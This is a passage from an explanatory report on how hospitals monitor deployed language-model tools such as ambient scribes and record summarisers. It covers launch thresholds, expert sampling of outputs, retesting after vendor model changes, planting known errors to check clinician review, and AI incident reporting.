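| Everyone eligible | Continuing automated checks, with major findings reported to the governance body |

These thresholds are low. If each of the five cases either passes or fails, a task that fails in one case in five has a 33% chance of passing all of them. Thirty runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. Only two of the 752 saved tasks had completed approval for general use, so the safety of the rest still depended heavily on the clinicians who used them.

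A hospital should also decide before launch what would make it stop using the tool, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends for limited launches. For example, it might suspend a letter-writing tool after finding one wrong dose in a signed letter. Without such a rule, staff who have come to like the tool may make excuses for the error.

### Expert review of samples

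After launch, many hospitals rely on staff to report problems. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own. Stanford's experience with ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record, supports this. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 5% of users gave feedback, and two-thirds of that feedback was positive.

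Stanford also took a 10% sample of conversations from the first 12 weeks after the general launch. It checked the 719 summaries in the sample against patients' records, using a method adapted from VeriFact. The summaries contained an average of 2.33 unsupported claims each, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. If the sample was typical, all the summaries from those 12 weeks contained about 17,000 unsupported claims.

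The rate had been 2.49 per summary in the pilot, so the pilot predicted performance after launch fairly well. In a manual review, most of the pilot errors involved the order of events, numbers, who had done what, and the general purpose of a care plan. These figures don't cover omissions, and they count errors in what the model wrote, which may be very different from what clinicians believed or copied into the record.

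For an ambient scribe, *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write or dictate their own brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI's. For a clinician with 20 visits a day, that is about one extra note a day. The method is good for finding omissions because the clinician has to recall what mattered without seeing the draft.

Hospitals can also sample more heavily where errors are more likely. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of British GPs, the 141 who used AI scribes reported errors most often in consultations that involved several people, complex histories or languages other than English.

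Someone other than the clinician who signed the note should do at least some of the checking. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes. They knew what had happened in the visit, but a clinician who missed an error when signing may well miss it again. A colleague with a recording or transcript could check the note independently.

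### Retesting after a change

Stanford keeps a set of test cases for each of its automated tasks, such as screening patients for transfer, with answers that clinicians have agreed on. The team reruns these cases when a vendor updates or withdraws a model. It also periodically re-extracts some of the same patients' data, because a change to the record system can make a tool fail even if the model stays the same.

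Changes to instructions, knowledge sources or the user interface can matter as much as a new model. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering revalidation after any of these changes. If an LLM judge scores the test, the hospital also needs to check that the judge has not changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest having the judge rescore a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases, and adding fresh cases because the fixed set may no longer resemble current patients.

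A model can also become more accurate but less useful as a second reader, which Amoei and colleagues call complementarity drift. Suppose an update reduces the model's errors in the audit example from 75 to 60, but the number that clinicians also make rises from 15 to 25. An ordinary accuracy test would show an improvement, but the model could catch 70 of the clinicians' 95 errors instead of 80.

Amoei and colleagues want a new audit after every material change, which is unrealistic if an adequate audit takes thousands of hours and the vendor updates the model every few months. A hospital could run a smaller fixed test after each update and save the full audit for a new use or a major new version. Both approaches require the vendor to tell the hospital when the model has changed.

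### Monitoring by capability or by tool

A hospital with 20 AI tools may struggle to monitor each one. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose organising this monitoring around the abilities that tools share, such as summarising, translating or extracting data. Hospitals monitored older prediction software, which did one task, for the drop in performance that usually follows a change in the patient population. A general language model may do dozens of tasks, and a weakness in summarising could affect discharge letters, visit notes and patient instructions.

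In an imagined example, a hospital uses three summarising tools that each occasionally leave something out, but too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports of these omissions, it finds that they occur when the input is too long, so it shortens the input for all three tools.

One benefit of combining results from several tools is that a rise in errors is easier to distinguish from chance. Suppose experts read 100 outputs a month from each of three tools, and about 2% normally contain a serious omission. If the rate rises to 5% in all three, each tool will have about five omissions instead of two. Even at the normal rate, a tool would have five or more in about one month in 20, so staff could easily dismiss the increase. Together, the three tools would have about 15 omissions instead of six, and at the normal rate a total that high would occur only about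 once in 1,000 months.

Combining the counts can also hide a problem in one tool. If that tool's omission rate rises to 8% while the others stay at 2%, its eight omissions are a clear warning, because chance would produce that many only about once in 1,000 months. The combined count of 12 is a much weaker warning, because chance would produce that many about once in 50 months.

Experience at Duke and Stanford provides some support for each approach. Duke found the dose error in one task, then protected every Scout user by changing the central instructions. In early pilots at Stanford, however, physicians in an ear, nose and throat clinic could use two-thirds of the summaries they received before visits, while nurses could use only one-eighth of their shift summaries. Although both tasks involved summarising, an average across them would not have shown how usable the summaries were in either.

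Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that some high-risk uses still need individual monitoring and that nobody has yet fully defined the list of capabilities. They also expect hospitals to group results by underlying model, which is difficult if the vendor does not disclose which model its product uses. Their proposal is conceptual, and they do not test it against monitoring each tool separately. Hospitals can use both approaches by labeling each sampled output with its tool and its capability, then counting the same errors by each label.

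### Signs that human review is failing

Monitoring the software does not show whether clinicians are still catching its errors. Usage logs offer some clues, which vary in strength.

Approval within seconds is good evidence that the clinician hasn't read the text. A 300-word note takes 75 seconds to read at about 240 words a minute, so a clinician who approves it after five seconds has at most skimmed it. A longer time is only weak evidence that the clinician read it, since the note may have been open during a phone call. Short reading times also don't measure how many errors get through.

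Falling edit rates are harder to interpret, because edits also fall when the drafts improve. Kellogg and colleagues list edits and acceptance rates as measures of user preference, but offer no evidence that these measures reveal poor review. The simulation with faulty message drafts also showed that clinicians can edit a draft without fixing its error.

An edit rate is more useful when the hospital also knows how many drafts contain errors. If experts find errors in 10% of drafts and clinicians edit only 3%, clinicians leave at least 70% of the drafts with errors uncorrected. The hospital cannot use this calculation to estimate how many errors clinicians miss when they edit most drafts, as they did in the Davis pilot of AI scribes.

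Approval rates are just as ambiguous, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes for prediction software. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes a formal review of an LLM judge if people override it more than 15% of the time. An upper limit like this can detect bad software, but it will miss a clinician who has stopped reading the output and so rarely overrides it. A hospital that wants to detect failing review therefore also needs a minimum override rate, below which it checks how clinicians are reviewing.

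A more direct method is to compare drafts with the signed versions. If experts find 20 errors in 400 drafts and eight remain in the signed versions, the miss rate is 40%. With so few errors, the true rate could be from about 22% to 61%, so the hospital would need a larger sample to detect a moderate change. The experts will also overlook some errors, particularly omissions.

Seeding the queue with known errors avoids that problem. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. In medicine, the best evidence for the method comes from the simulations with faulty message drafts and wrong diagnostic advice. These experiments show that seeding can expose poor review, but they don't show how well it would work in a busy clinic.

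A hospital would need to plant only a few errors in each clinician's queue. Altering one in 200 of the 7,545 notes in the Davis pilot would have produced about 38 errors, enough to distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 60%, but not 30% from 40%.

A planted error could reach a real patient. To prevent this, the software could intercept the altered note when the clinician approves it, reveal the error and restore the original text. Using invented patients would be safer still, but clinicians might recognise that they aren't real. Staff should know that the programme exists. This may make them read more carefully, which would benefit patients but could make the measured miss rate lower than it would be without planted errors.

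### Incident reports

A hospital can learn from a mistake only if someone notices it and can tell that AI was involved. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the US veterans' health system had no specific way to report AI incidents and no label to identify AI-written notes afterwards. It therefore could not easily detect patterns of error. Staff could use two general chatbots with patient information, but the health system could not measure how often they used them for clinical work. Of 135 chatbot instructions that staff had shared with colleagues, 79 were clinical.

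The department's leaders compared these chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for the results. Yet they classed an ambient scribe as high-impact, so it needed testing and human oversight before use, even though staff used the chatbots to draft clinical notes too. The department accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations, and the third in principle. It has begun work on adding AI-related events to its reporting system. Other US health systems are introducing AI flags and central reporting, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

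National data on AI errors in health care are only beginning to emerge. ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, surveyed 124 leaders in safety, quality, risk and compliance. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* reports that nearly a third had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected care. That 9% is about 11 people, and the survey covered all kinds of AI, so it cannot show how often language models harm patients.

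ECRI now accepts reports of AI errors and near misses from across the country. Its engineers and clinical specialists investigate each report and can issue a warning if other hospitals are at risk, according to HIT Consultant.

Staff will still not report most errors that seem routine. In the British survey, 32% of GPs who used scribes found errors often or always, and 14% of users reported errors with significant or critical implications. A busy GP who corrects a wrong dose before signing is unlikely to fill in a form about it. A rise in reports may also mean that staff have become better at noticing errors, so hospitals should not treat a low count as proof of safety.

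### How many hospitals monitor their tools

The best national figures on monitoring are for predictive AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated or monitored at least some of it after launch. Only 58% had done so for all or most of their models, and 18% did not know, which is worrying because the person who answered was usually the chief information officer or someone in a similar role.

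Generative AI has spread quickly since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Ambient scribes were in use at 73% of hospitals, software that writes patient messages at 42%, and chatbots for patients at 32%. The 79% figure for monitoring may not apply to these tools, because their output is harder to check than a risk score.

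Testing before launch seems common but varies in rigor. In UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders, 92% said they evaluated other companies' AI tools before use. Their methods ranged from formal protocols to small pilots and informal checks, and only 44% had a dedicated testing environment. The sample is very small, and UPMC has built its own testing platform.

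Smaller and independent hospitals are probably further behind. Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems were more likely to test predictive AI locally for accuracy and bias. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that hospitals share their monitoring results. For example, if ten small hospitals used the same AI scribe with the same settings, each could read 30 notes a month and together they would have a monthly sample of 300.
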